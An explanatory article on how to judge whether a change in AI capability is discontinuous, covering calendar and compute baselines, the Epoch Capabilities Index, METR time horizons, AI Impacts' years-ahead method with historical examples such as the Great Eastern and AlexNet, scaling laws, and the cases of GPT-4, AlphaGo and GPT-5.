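# How to decide whether an AI capability change is discontinuous

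## What does it mean to call an AI capability change discontinuous?

A change in AI capability is discontinuous if it departs sharply from the way AI systems had been improving. People who study AI risk care about such changes because they would leave developers and governments less time to react. *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, a page by the research group AI Impacts, links discontinuities on the way to AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work) to one party gaining a decisive strategic advantage and to a single, very important deployment event. Observers have also disagreed about whether actual systems, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, were discontinuous advances, and have drawn opposite conclusions from the same scores.

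The invented series in the table shows how that can happen. For each year, it gives the best score any AI system had reached on some test by the end of that year, and the computation used to train that system.

| Year | Best score | Training compute (2021 = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 100 | 1 |
| 2022 | 104 | 3 |
| 2023 | 108 | 9 |
| 2024 | 112 | 27 |
| 2025 | 124 | 729 |

The test score is the capability metric, and the frontier is the best score reached by any system in a stated group up to a given date. The frontier rose by 4 points a year up to 2024, and extending that trend gives a predicted score of 116 for 2025. The new system scored 124, so the residual (the difference between the observed and predicted scores) is 8 points. The change looks like a jump because the gain of 12 points over the 2024 frontier equals three years of progress at the old rate.

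But each tripling of training compute had also brought 4 points. The 2025 system used 27 times the compute of its predecessor, which is three triplings, so a prediction from compute gives 124 and a residual of zero. Both calculations are correct, but they use different baselines, meaning the progress expected without a discontinuity. The calendar is probably the better baseline for judging whether the world had less warning than usual, while compute is better for judging whether developers found a better method. The compute baseline also suggests that the unusual event of 2025 was the spending.

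### Four claims that share a word

Even with the baseline settled, "discontinuous" can mean several things. One is a level jump, a one-off gain that puts a system above the earlier trend, whatever the pace afterwards. If the invented frontier then reaches 128 in 2026 and 132 in 2027, it has returned to growing 4 points a year but remains 8 points above the old trend line.

If it goes on to 136 and 148 instead, the rate has permanently tripled, which is a slope change and can happen without any single outstanding system. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, made a claim of this kind in November 2026 after an 11-week investigation inside Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on an index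 that combines many benchmarks.

Progress can also be very fast without departing from its trend. A quantity that doubles every few months soon becomes very large, yet each new value may be what the earlier doublings would have led one to expect. AI Impacts applies this reasoning to an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. It argues that each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the process would not strictly be a discontinuity, though people living through it might find it hard to tell the difference. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a smooth rise to very powerful AI could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one.

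The remaining claim is about consequences. Suppose a job has 20 independent steps, and one failure ruins the result. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes about 36% of jobs (0.95 to the power of 20). At 99%, it finishes about 82%. A modest gain per step, perhaps fully on trend, could therefore turn a tool that nobody would trust into one that an entire industry adopts within a quarter. Conversely, a large jump in a system that its developer keeps in-house may change little elsewhere for months.

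In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), Paul Christiano defines "slow takeoff" as requiring a complete four-year interval in which world output doubles before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. This definition tests for a pattern of economic growth rather than a jump on a capability metric. As *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out, AI could improve gradually and still have no major effect on output until it was close to transforming the economy.

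### Why the mathematical definition does not settle it

In mathematics, a function f is continuous at a time t if f(s) stays within any chosen distance of f(t) whenever s is close enough to t. Checking this requires values at times arbitrarily near t, but AI releases supply only a few dated scores, weeks or months apart. A step function can pass through any finite set of such points, and so can a smooth curve (for n different dates, some polynomial of degree n − 1 or lower always does). The scores alone therefore can't show whether the change was discontinuous in the mathematical sense.

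The frontier, measured as the best score so far, stays flat until a better system appears, then rises at once. By the textbook definition, every new record is therefore a discontinuity, even one that beats the old record by a tenth of a point. If we instead assume that ability grew gradually inside the laboratories and that the jumps merely reflect release dates, we can draw a smooth curve, and no release is ever a discontinuity. Changes in slope raise the same problem. A sharp corner in the trend is a discontinuity in its rate of change, but a curve that rounds the corner off over a fortnight is also consistent with the data.

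So the useful question is how large the step was compared with the step expected from earlier progress over an interval of the same length.

### The measures

The most familiar capability metric is a benchmark score, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a system gets right. It is informative only in the middle of its range. Ho, Denain and colleagues note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) that OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the top of the range, good and excellent models all score close to 100%. Most benchmarks reach that ceiling within years or even months, which is too soon for them to show a long trend.

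The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, joins many benchmarks into one series. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number at 41. The method is item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. A mark depends on how able the student is and on how hard the paper was. If enough students have sat overlapping papers, a statistician can estimate abilities and difficulties together and place both on one scale. In the ECI, models take the place of students and benchmarks the place of exam items. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score of a model on a benchmark as

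expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D the benchmark's difficulty, and α a slope that governs how quickly scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When C equals D the expected score is 50%.

The same underlying gain can look like a much bigger jump on a benchmark with a steeper slope. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, with ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model that moves from an ECI of 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

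Epoch AI sets the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. The index has no natural unit, so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. If the frontier starts to gain points twice as fast, Epoch AI interprets that as faster progress. The main simplification is that one number represents everything a model can do, so the index could hide a large improvement in a specialised skill. For example, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their single number predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images.

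METR's time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take skilled people. METR times people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs the AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve for its chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%. A two-hour horizon does not mean that the system works unattended for two hours, or that it has a 50% chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

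When METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), it found that the frontier horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. But Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, applied item response theory to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The task suite can also lack tasks hard enough to measure stronger systems. METR warned in 2026 that readings above 16 hours were unreliable, so the suite could have shown a jump past that point but not its size. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, extended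 the range with much longer and more open-ended tasks, as Newsroom America reported in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

A model's performance depends on both training compute and inference compute. Training compute is the total computation used to train the model before release, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic operations. Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses to answer, and it grows with longer reasoning and repeated attempts. The same model can therefore have several scores. In Epoch AI's data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36% on a mock mathematics competition in its ordinary mode and 78% when allowed to reason at length before answering. Its scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in those two modes were 138.07 and 142.50. Comparing the higher score with an earlier model's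 score in ordinary mode would count some of the effect of extra inference compute as an improvement in the model itself.

### What a criterion has to fix

A workable criterion for discontinuity specifies the metric, the group of systems, the baseline, the size of change that counts as discontinuous, how much error to allow for, and the date of judgement. If it omits any of these, two careful people can still reach different answers.

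The metric includes the kind of work tested and the test conditions, such as the harness (the software around the model, which sets its tools, memory, number of attempts and budget). METR's tasks have mostly been self-contained and checkable by computer. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the horizon on real tasks inside OpenAI, at 80% success, grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would imply. The two series cover different work, so the gap doesn't make METR's measurements wrong, but it is a good reason to doubt that a jump in one would appear in the other.

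The date of a break can shift by a year depending on which developers' models are counted. In a November 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist observed that the industry's ECI frontier began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models (trained to work through a problem at length before answering) arrived. When the data are split by developer, the 2024 acceleration shows up in OpenAI's models but not in Anthropic's, which had a similar acceleration in late 2025. The data for single developers are sparse and noisy, as nostalgebraist acknowledges, but in principle progress can speed up for the industry as a whole without speeding up at one of its leading firms.

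A capability change can be judged discontinuous against several baselines, mainly the earlier rate of progress, the gain predicted from added compute, and what informed observers expected. Each baseline involves further choices, such as how many past years to use and whether to fit a straight line or a curve. AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years of past progress it equals, and says that it uses judgement when extrapolating.

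How large a change must be to count as discontinuous is a convention that depends on the type of change claimed. For a jump in level, the threshold is a minimum residual (the gap between the observed result and the earlier trend), measured in points or years of progress. For a change in slope, it is a minimum ratio of the rate of progress after the break to the rate before it.

Error can obscure either. Suppose the true value behind the invented score of 124 could lie anywhere from 118 to 130. The residual is then 2 to 14 points, or half a year to three and a half years of progress at the old rate. The system is above the line, but it is unclear whether it is far above. The baseline also has error, since real scores never fall on a line as neatly as these do. METR's 95% interval for its 1.9-fold acceleration ran from 1.5 to 2.8. That is fairly strong evidence of a speed-up, if one accepts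 the statistical model, but much weaker evidence about its size.

The date matters because a level jump and a slope change can begin with the same data point. The invented series has too little data to distinguish them at the end of 2025, but enough by 2027. Earlier scores may also change in the meantime, because Epoch AI re-estimates the whole index when new results come in.

A full criterion for the invented series might count a system as a level jump if, one year after its release, the low end of its score's 90% interval is still at least 1.5 years of progress above a straight line through the frontier scores of the preceding four years. The 2025 system passes if its interval runs from 122 to 126, because 122 is 6 points above the line, or exactly 1.5 years of progress. It fails if the line is fitted against training compute instead of time, because its residual is then zero.

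## How many years of earlier progress did the change equal?

One way to measure a jump is to estimate how many years the earlier trend would have taken to make the same progress. AI Impacts used this measure in a historical study between 2015 and 2020. The study covers ships, bridges, explosives and telegraphs as well as AI because, before drawing conclusions about AI, the group wanted to know how often and in what circumstances technologies in general make such jumps.

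### The calculation

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* starts with a metric that has a usable history, such as the size of the largest warship. Researchers look at the data up to the result in question and judge by eye whether the metric had been growing by a constant amount each year (a linear trend) or by a constant percentage (an exponential one). They assume one of these two shapes unless the data very clearly follow another. They tend to treat a curve that doesn't bend upwards as linear, and lean towards exponential when in doubt.

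The rate comes from just two points, the earliest in the chosen stretch of history and the last one before the new result. The researchers divide the gain between those points by the time between them, and don't fit a line through the points in the middle. For a linear trend, the size of the discontinuity is then

discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) / yearly rate − years since the last value

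In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development raises it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. Dividing the residual by the old rate gives the same answer. The trend would have reached 610 by now, so the new value is 190 units above it, which equals 95 years of progress at 2 units a year.

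The subtraction matters a lot in short series. The hypothetical 2025 system's gain equalled three years of progress, but the system was only two years ahead of schedule.

For an exponential trend, the same formula applies to the logarithms of the values. Suppose the metric in the example was at 500 units fifty years before it reached 600. It grew by 2 units a year if the trend was linear, or about 0.365% a year if it was exponential. Growing from 600 to 800 at 0.365% a year takes 79 years, so the same data give a discontinuity of 74 years with an exponential trend, compared with 95 with a linear one.

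AI Impacts reports every discontinuity of at least ten years, calling those under 100 years moderate and the rest large, so the 95-year example is moderate. It does not score a result with fewer than two earlier data points, or one for which earlier records are probably missing. Metrics that start from zero are also a problem, because the formula divides by the earlier rate of progress. AI Impacts gives the example of the number of scooters of a particular brand, which goes from zero to one on the first day of production and so makes infinitely many years of progress in one step. The same problem arises with an AI benchmark on which every earlier system scored 0%.

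The number of years can also be large because the trend line is unreliable. If the earlier points are few or scattered, the next one can easily miss the line. A researcher therefore labels a jump "robust" only if they judge it a clear departure from an established trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) found that argon flashes put the record for artificial light intensity roughly 1,000 years ahead of its trend in 1943, but didn't label the jump robust because the earlier data were so sparse.

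The formula doesn't count catching up as a discontinuity. If a metric stands still for a century and then makes a century's progress in a day, the formula subtracts the hundred years elapsed from the hundred years of progress and gives zero. This makes sense for judging whether something arrived early, but less sense for judging whether people had warning, since a leap after a hundred years without progress would surprise nearly everyone. The result also depends on measuring from the date of the last record. If someone re-enters the unchanged best value every December, they subtract only one year instead of a hundred and find a very large discontinuity in the same history.

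### Where one trend ends and the next begins

After a single fast result, AI Impacts generally still expects progress to continue at the old rate. After two fast results in a row, it accepts that the pace has changed and starts a new trend at the third point.

Superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance below some threshold temperature, are one example. By AI Impacts' figures, the highest known threshold rose by about 0.41 kelvin a year from 1911 until 1986, when physicists found a new class of ceramic superconductors. The first of these was 26 years ahead of the trend. The next year, another ceramic raised the record from 35 to 93 kelvin. At the earlier rate, that 58-kelvin gain would have taken 141 years. It took one year, so the discontinuity was 140 years. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times the old rate. Under the formula, these advances count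 as a series of level jumps, but the slope of the longer-term trend also changed.

Discontinuities and sharp changes in growth rate seem to occur together often. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported that 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends had at least one fairly sharp change in growth rate, and that in 14 of those 15 a sharp change coincided with a discontinuity. She described this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, a big jump is a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

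The method can also miss a change in slope. Around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, growth in the land speed record rose from 1.8 miles per hour a year to 164. Yet when AI Impacts fitted a single linear trend to all the records, it found no discontinuity of more than ten years, because the new records came so close together that none was far ahead of the one before. Splitting the history into several shorter trends produces four discontinuities, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. AI developers also release models in quick succession, so an acceleration spread over ten releases might never produce a discontinuity by this measure.

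The number of years can depend more on when the trend starts than on the size of the jump. AI Impacts found that the Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure existing at the time. The jump was the same in both series, from 169 metres to 300. For the tallest structure ever built, AI Impacts used the average growth since about 10,000 BC, 1.4 centimetres a year. For the tallest existing freestanding structure, it used a new trend starting in 1874, with growth of 2.2 metres a year. The 131-metre gain equals about 9,500 years of growth at the first rate and 59 at the second. The 54-year figure is probably more sensible, because nobody in 1889 would have forecast building heights from average growth since 10,000 BC, but it relies on a trend only ten years old.

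### What the historical search found

By April 2020 the researchers had studied 37 trends by Grace's count, or 38 according to the project's own page. They found ten events that caused a large robust discontinuity in at least one metric, and five that caused a moderate robust one. Another 48 events were at least ten years ahead of their best-guess trends, but those trends were too unclear for the gaps to be remarkable. The table includes seven of the ten large robust events.

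| Event | Metric | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy released per weight of explosive | about 7,000 years |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message across the Atlantic | 2,085 years |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 years |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | about 400 years |
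| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 years |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 years |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 years |

Some of these jumps look smaller on a related metric. The 1858 telegraph was so slow that a ship would have been faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words. Aeroplanes had been improving for sixteen years before 1919, but that progress could not affect the Atlantic record until one had the range to cross. The first crossing then added years of gains in speed to the record at once. Grace argues that someone following rockets could likewise have predicted the missile's jump, because a ballistic missile must travel extremely fast to cross an ocean at all.

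Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, contained a large robust discontinuity. The researchers went looking for jumps, so this share does not estimate the chance that an arbitrary technology will have one. They collected around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty, and searching for images of abrupt graphs, then pursued the cases that looked promising and had data. AI Impacts says its figures could serve at most as a loose upper bound for similar trends. Even in this collection, only about 1.4% of new data points were large robust discontinuities.

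Nuño Sempere tried to estimate a base rate in *a prior for technological discontinuities*. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors presumably hadn't chosen them for their jumps, read up on each one, and judged that 12 had seen a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of those would count as large and robust under AI Impacts' standards, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The main weakness is that he judged each case quickly. One commenter, who had worked on AI Impacts' study, replied that its researchers had looked into eight of the 50 and found discontinuities in three. Sempere had marked seven of those eight as plausibly big. So 8% is a rough guess, but it is about technologies in general.

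### Chess ratings and image recognition

Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither had a discontinuity of ten years or more. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays chess programs against one another on standard hardware. The ratings use the Elo scale, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. From 1984 to 2018, the best program's rating rose in a nearly straight line. The one notable departure, in 2008, equaled four years of earlier progress.

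Even that may overstate how much the programs had improved. In 2008 the association moved some programs to a faster computer at about the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Two other rating lists that had not changed their hardware also jumped, but by less, so the new program was a real advance. Part of the Swedish list's jump, however, came from the faster computer. The average program on that list gained 120 points, which is roughly the difference between the list's jump and the jumps on the other two.

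The other case is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition, in which programs label photographs. In 2010 and 2011 every team had mislabelled at least 25% of the images, and AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts AlexNet three years ahead of the trend using the raw error rate, four using its logarithm, and six using its reciprocal. It tries the alternatives because cutting the error rate from 50% to 49% is presumably easier than cutting it from 2% to 1%, so equal steps in the raw rate may not be equal steps in ability.

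All three numbers are based on a trend measured over one interval, from 2010 to 2011. AI Impacts acknowledges that the shape of a curve through two points is entirely ambiguous. An unusually slow 2011 for image recognition would make AlexNet look further ahead than it was, and an unusually good year would have the opposite effect. The chess result is much better evidence of steady progress because it covers 34 years, but it concerns one game.

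### Eleven jumps or none

Whether a change counts as discontinuous can depend on the shape of the curve fitted to earlier progress, even when the data go back centuries. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* follows the largest Royal Navy battleships from 1637 to 1876, and treats growth as linear until around 1800 and exponential after that. Measured against this trend, tonnage (an old measure of cargo capacity) had eleven discontinuities of more than ten years, and displacement (the ship's weight) had six. The biggest came from HMS Warrior, an iron-hulled warship of 1860, which was 77 years ahead of the trend in tonnage and 59 in displacement.

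But the tonnage record also fits a hyperbola, a curve that grows ever faster and becomes infinite at a finite date. The version that AI Impacts used is

1 / tonnage³ = c × year + d

where c and d are constants chosen to fit the data. The left-hand side fell in roughly a straight line and would have reached zero, which means infinite tonnage, in about 1869. Measured against this curve, no warship was more than ten years early. Warrior's lead shrinks from 77 years to nine. Displacement also has no discontinuity of more than ten years on a hyperbolic trend.

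The answer can depend heavily on the choice of earlier trend, as it does for the Great Eastern, a civilian ship launched in 1858. Its tonnage was 22,990, compared with 3,853 for the largest naval ship three years earlier. Naval tonnage had grown by about 0.43% a year since 1637. At that rate, a sixfold increase takes 419 years, so the Great Eastern was 416 years early. If the trend starts in 1839, when the record was 3,104 tons, growth is about 1.35% a year and the lead is roughly 130 years. If the trend is modeled as a hyperbola, the lead is 11 years.

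The 11-year figure is weaker evidence against a jump than it seems, because a hyperbola is a poor baseline near the date at which it becomes infinite. This one became infinite in 1869, so a ship launched in 1858 could not have been more than 11 years early, whatever its size. The hyperbola's later predictions were also badly wrong, since more than forty years passed before anyone built a ship that beat the Great Eastern in length or gross tonnage.

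Ordinary warships beat the baseline by a decade or more on eleven occasions, so the baseline was probably too slow. AI Impacts itself suggests that warship growth may have been closer to hyperbolic than exponential for most of the period. The Great Eastern is a real jump on any curve that doesn't rise to infinite ship size, but several of the smaller discontinuities could just reflect an accelerating trend. The same doubt applies to an AI metric whose growth has been accelerating, because later systems will look like jumps when compared with a constant growth rate taken from its early years.

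### A threshold in months

On a slow trend, ten years of progress is a very small change. At 0.43% a year, ships become about 4% larger in ten years. HMS Victoria, launched in 1859, counts as a 12-year discontinuity even though it was only 7% larger than the previous naval record.

On a fast trend, ten years of progress is a very large change. METR originally estimated that the 50% time horizon of frontier AI systems doubled about every seven months. At that pace, ten years is about 17 doublings, or a factor of about 145,000. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. To be ten years ahead of it, a model released on the same day would have needed a horizon of about 165 working years, at 2,000 hours a year.

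A benchmark's maximum score limits how many years of progress a change can equal. If a benchmark stands at 40% and rises by 20 points a year, only three years of progress remain, so no system can be ten years ahead. On ImageNet in 2012, AlexNet's improvement in raw error was worth about four years of progress at the earlier rate, and removing the remaining 16.4 points of error would have been worth about seven more. Since one year had passed, even a program that labelled every image correctly would have been only about ten years early, just at the ten-year threshold. AlexNet's failure to reach that threshold is therefore very weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth.

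In the discussion under *a prior for technological discontinuities*, a commenter made a similar calculation for spending. A secret American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project might have cost $1 trillion, compared with about $100 million for the AI projects of the time. At the rate developers were then scaling up computation, that 10,000-fold increase would have put the project slightly less than four years ahead, too few to count as a discontinuity under AI Impacts' method.

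An obvious remedy is to set the threshold in months. For a metric that doubles at a steady pace, the conversion is

months ahead = doubling time in months × log₂(observed value / predicted value)

If horizons double every seven months, a system is six months ahead when its horizon is 1.8 times the predicted one, and a year ahead when it is 3.3 times. A single release could plausibly produce gains of this size, and months are a more useful unit than years for a case such as Claude Mythos Preview.

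However, small errors matter more at this scale. If the true horizon could be half or double the measured one, the system's position on the trend is uncertain by seven months in either direction. A six-month threshold would then count a lot of noise as discontinuity. The minimum lead has to be well above both the measurement error and the usual scatter of earlier results around the line. AI Impacts tries to judge this with its "robust" label.

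Another option is to divide the size of the discontinuity, in years, by the length of the earlier trend. The Great Eastern's discontinuity was 416 years, or 1.9 times the 218 years of naval history before it. AlexNet's was three to six years, or three to six times the single year of history before it, so AlexNet's discontinuity was larger by this measure. This removes the bias against fast-moving fields, but it also produces larger ratios for shorter histories, which provide less evidence about the normal rate of progress.

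The threshold could instead depend on how quickly people can respond. Another commenter on Sempere's post thought that researchers can make almost anything look continuous if they dig through enough archives, and that it is better to ask whether the effects were sudden for other large groups and their decision-making. A nine-month lead would not have mattered to a nineteenth-century navy that took years to build a ship, but it would use up all the time available to a government that needs nine months to arrange tests of a new AI capability.

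## Was the gain larger than the added training compute predicts?

A system can be far more capable than the trend over time predicts because its developer spent far more on training it than anyone had spent before. Plotting capability against training compute instead of time accounts for this. A change then counts as discontinuous only if the new system lies well above the trend line for earlier systems.

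### Scaling laws

For language models, one such line is unusually regular. Developers track a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text, and loss falls smoothly as training compute grows. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) writes the relationship as

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants that researchers estimate from smaller training runs. The exponent b is negative, so the loss falls towards c, the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute the developer adds because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers call an equation of this kind a scaling law.

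The curve is very flat. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that nearly all studies that leave out c find an exponent of about −0.05, so ten times the compute lowers the loss by only 11%. For the part of the loss above c, it reports an exponent of about −0.154, so ten times the compute lowers that part by 30%.

On this baseline, the residual is the gap between the predicted and observed loss, and a small gap can correspond to a large difference in compute. Suppose a new model's loss is 5% below the prediction and the exponent is −0.05. Matching that loss with the old recipe (the earlier combination of algorithms, data and training methods) would have taken (1/0.95)²⁰, or about 2.8, times as much compute.

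The compute-equivalent gain expresses an improvement as a multiple of training compute. To calculate it, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compare the performance of a model trained with compute C with and without the improvement. They then estimate C′, the compute that the unimproved model would have needed to match the improved one, and divide C′ by C. A gain of 1 means that the model performs as the old trend predicts for its compute, and a gain of 5 means that it does as well as an old-recipe model trained with five times as much.

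Davidson and colleagues applied this to improvements that developers make after the main training run. Toolformer, a small model with access to a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on tests of mathematics and factual knowledge, although GPT-3 had used about 20 times the compute. Most of the improvements they surveyed had gains above 5 on some benchmark, typically for less than 1% of the original training cost. A fivefold residual on one benchmark is therefore not unusual, and it may be limited to similar tasks. For example, training a model to follow instructions produced a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions but none on many other language tests.

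### The same gain with three different budgets

Suppose developers have been increasing training compute 5-fold a year, and that this explains all earlier progress. A year after the last frontier model, a new one performs as well as the old recipe would have with 25 times the previous model's compute. Whether this gain is larger than the added compute predicts depends on how much compute the developer added.

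| Actual rise in compute | Compute-equivalent gain | Verdict against compute | Lead over the calendar trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25-fold | 1 | On the line | One year |
| 5-fold | 5 | Above the line | One year |
| None | 25 | Far above the line | One year |

The frontier made two years of progress in one year in all three cases, so we can't tell them apart by how quickly it advanced. The total gain is the rise in compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain, here 25 × 1, 5 × 5 or 1 × 25. The whole advance came from added compute in the first case and from better methods or data in the last.

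### GPT-4 and AlphaGo

OpenAI made the best-known forecast from a scaling law shortly after it began training GPT-4. It fitted the formula to models trained with the same methods and at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. The prediction was very accurate, so by this baseline GPT-4's loss was not discontinuous.

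The small models shared GPT-4's methods, so the line fitted to them already included anything OpenAI had learned since GPT-3. A large miss would have shown that these methods behaved differently at scale, but an accurate forecast doesn't rule out that they were better than GPT-3's. Loss is also only loosely connected to what people can do with a model, and OpenAI claimed to have predicted only "some aspects" of GPT-4's performance.

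*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, by tmychow, applied a similar check to GPT-4.5, using benchmark scores instead of loss. It estimated the effect of compute from eight Llama 3 models, which Meta had released within eight months, so their methods probably differed little. Given ten times GPT-4's pre-training compute (pre-training is the main run, in which a model learns from a huge body of text), GPT-4.5 was on the predicted trend or somewhat above it. Merely being on the trend would be unimpressive, because OpenAI released GPT-4.5 about two years after GPT-4, and better methods should have put it above the trend by then.

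The dispute over AlphaGo is also about hardware, but mostly the hardware a program uses while it plays. In October 2015, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the European Go champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. The president of the British Go Association called the result a "large, sudden jump in strength". Just before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016, Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that much of the jump came from computing power.

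DeepMind published ratings for AlphaGo on many machines. In DeepMind's main comparison, AlphaGo ran on 48 ordinary processors and 8 GPUs (the graphics chips that run neural networks) and was far stronger than the earlier programs. Brundage found that with one GPU instead of eight, AlphaGo would have been only slightly above Crazy Stone and Zen, the leading earlier programs, and possibly not above Zen's newest version. The largest AlphaGo used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs. More hardware alone raised the program's Elo rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000, the difference between an amateur and a professional.

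The older record is hard to adjust for hardware because programs had competed on very different machines. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, from computer-go.info, notes that an event in November 2014 used two-core laptops, while AlphaGo's match eleven months later used 1,202 processors. The natural test would have been to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's, but Brundage had no such result. The nearest rival, a Facebook program, used a different mix of chips and had gone offline.

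Brundage also gives evidence that AlphaGo used better methods. Its neural networks outperformed earlier programs even without searching through future moves, which those programs relied on. He thought AlphaGo was probably still better on equal hardware, though by much less than the headline comparison implied, and that it "isn't obvious" whether it departed from a properly adjusted trend. That seems right, because the ratings show that hardware explains a large part of the jump, but not that it explains all of it.

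Brundage also extended the hardware trend from two seconds of thinking per move to about five minutes, which gave a forecast rating of around 3,500, roughly Lee Sedol's level. AlphaGo went on to beat Lee 4–1. This is consistent with the forecast but doesn't confirm it, because DeepMind had been improving the program in the meantime.

### GPT-5 and the shrinking training run

For GPT-5, the two baselines differ in the opposite direction from AlphaGo. Each whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before. If GPT-5 had followed that pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out only months earlier.

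A rough compute-equivalent gain is possible using the capability scores of Ho and colleagues, who relate capability to training compute by

capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k measures how much compute helps and b measures the quality of the recipe. A residual of r points then equals a compute-equivalent gain of e^(r/k). On their original scale, which differs from that of the public ECI, GPT-4.5 scored 2.09 and GPT-5 scored 2.65 in its high-reasoning mode. Their average k is 0.168, so GPT-4.5's recipe would have needed about 28 times as much compute to close the gap of 0.56. GPT-5 started from less compute, so the gain is larger still.

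The figure of 28 is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Llama models and got values between 0.12 and 0.20. With those values, the same gap gives a figure between 16 and 106. Some of the gain also comes from the inference compute GPT-5 uses for reasoning. Even so, GPT-5 is clearly above the line, because it scored higher with less training compute.

GPT-5's score was close to what the trend over time predicted. OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, had already scored 2.51, and GPT-5 scored 0.14 points higher a little under four months later. Ho and colleagues estimate that the frontier score rises by 0.55 points a year, so a gain of 0.14 points would take about three months.

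Epoch AI's explanation is post-training, the training that follows pre-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made tripling post-training compute at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. If pre-training uses 100 units of compute and post-training uses 1, tripling post-training raises the total by only 2%, but may help as much as tripling the total compute. On a chart of total training compute, this would look like a threefold jump in efficiency.

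Epoch AI estimates that the new methods let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its example, the pre-training cost falls from $200 million to $20 million while post-training stays at $2 million. It also warned that post-training was growing too fast to stay cheap for much more than a year, after which tripling it would cost about as much as tripling the whole budget.

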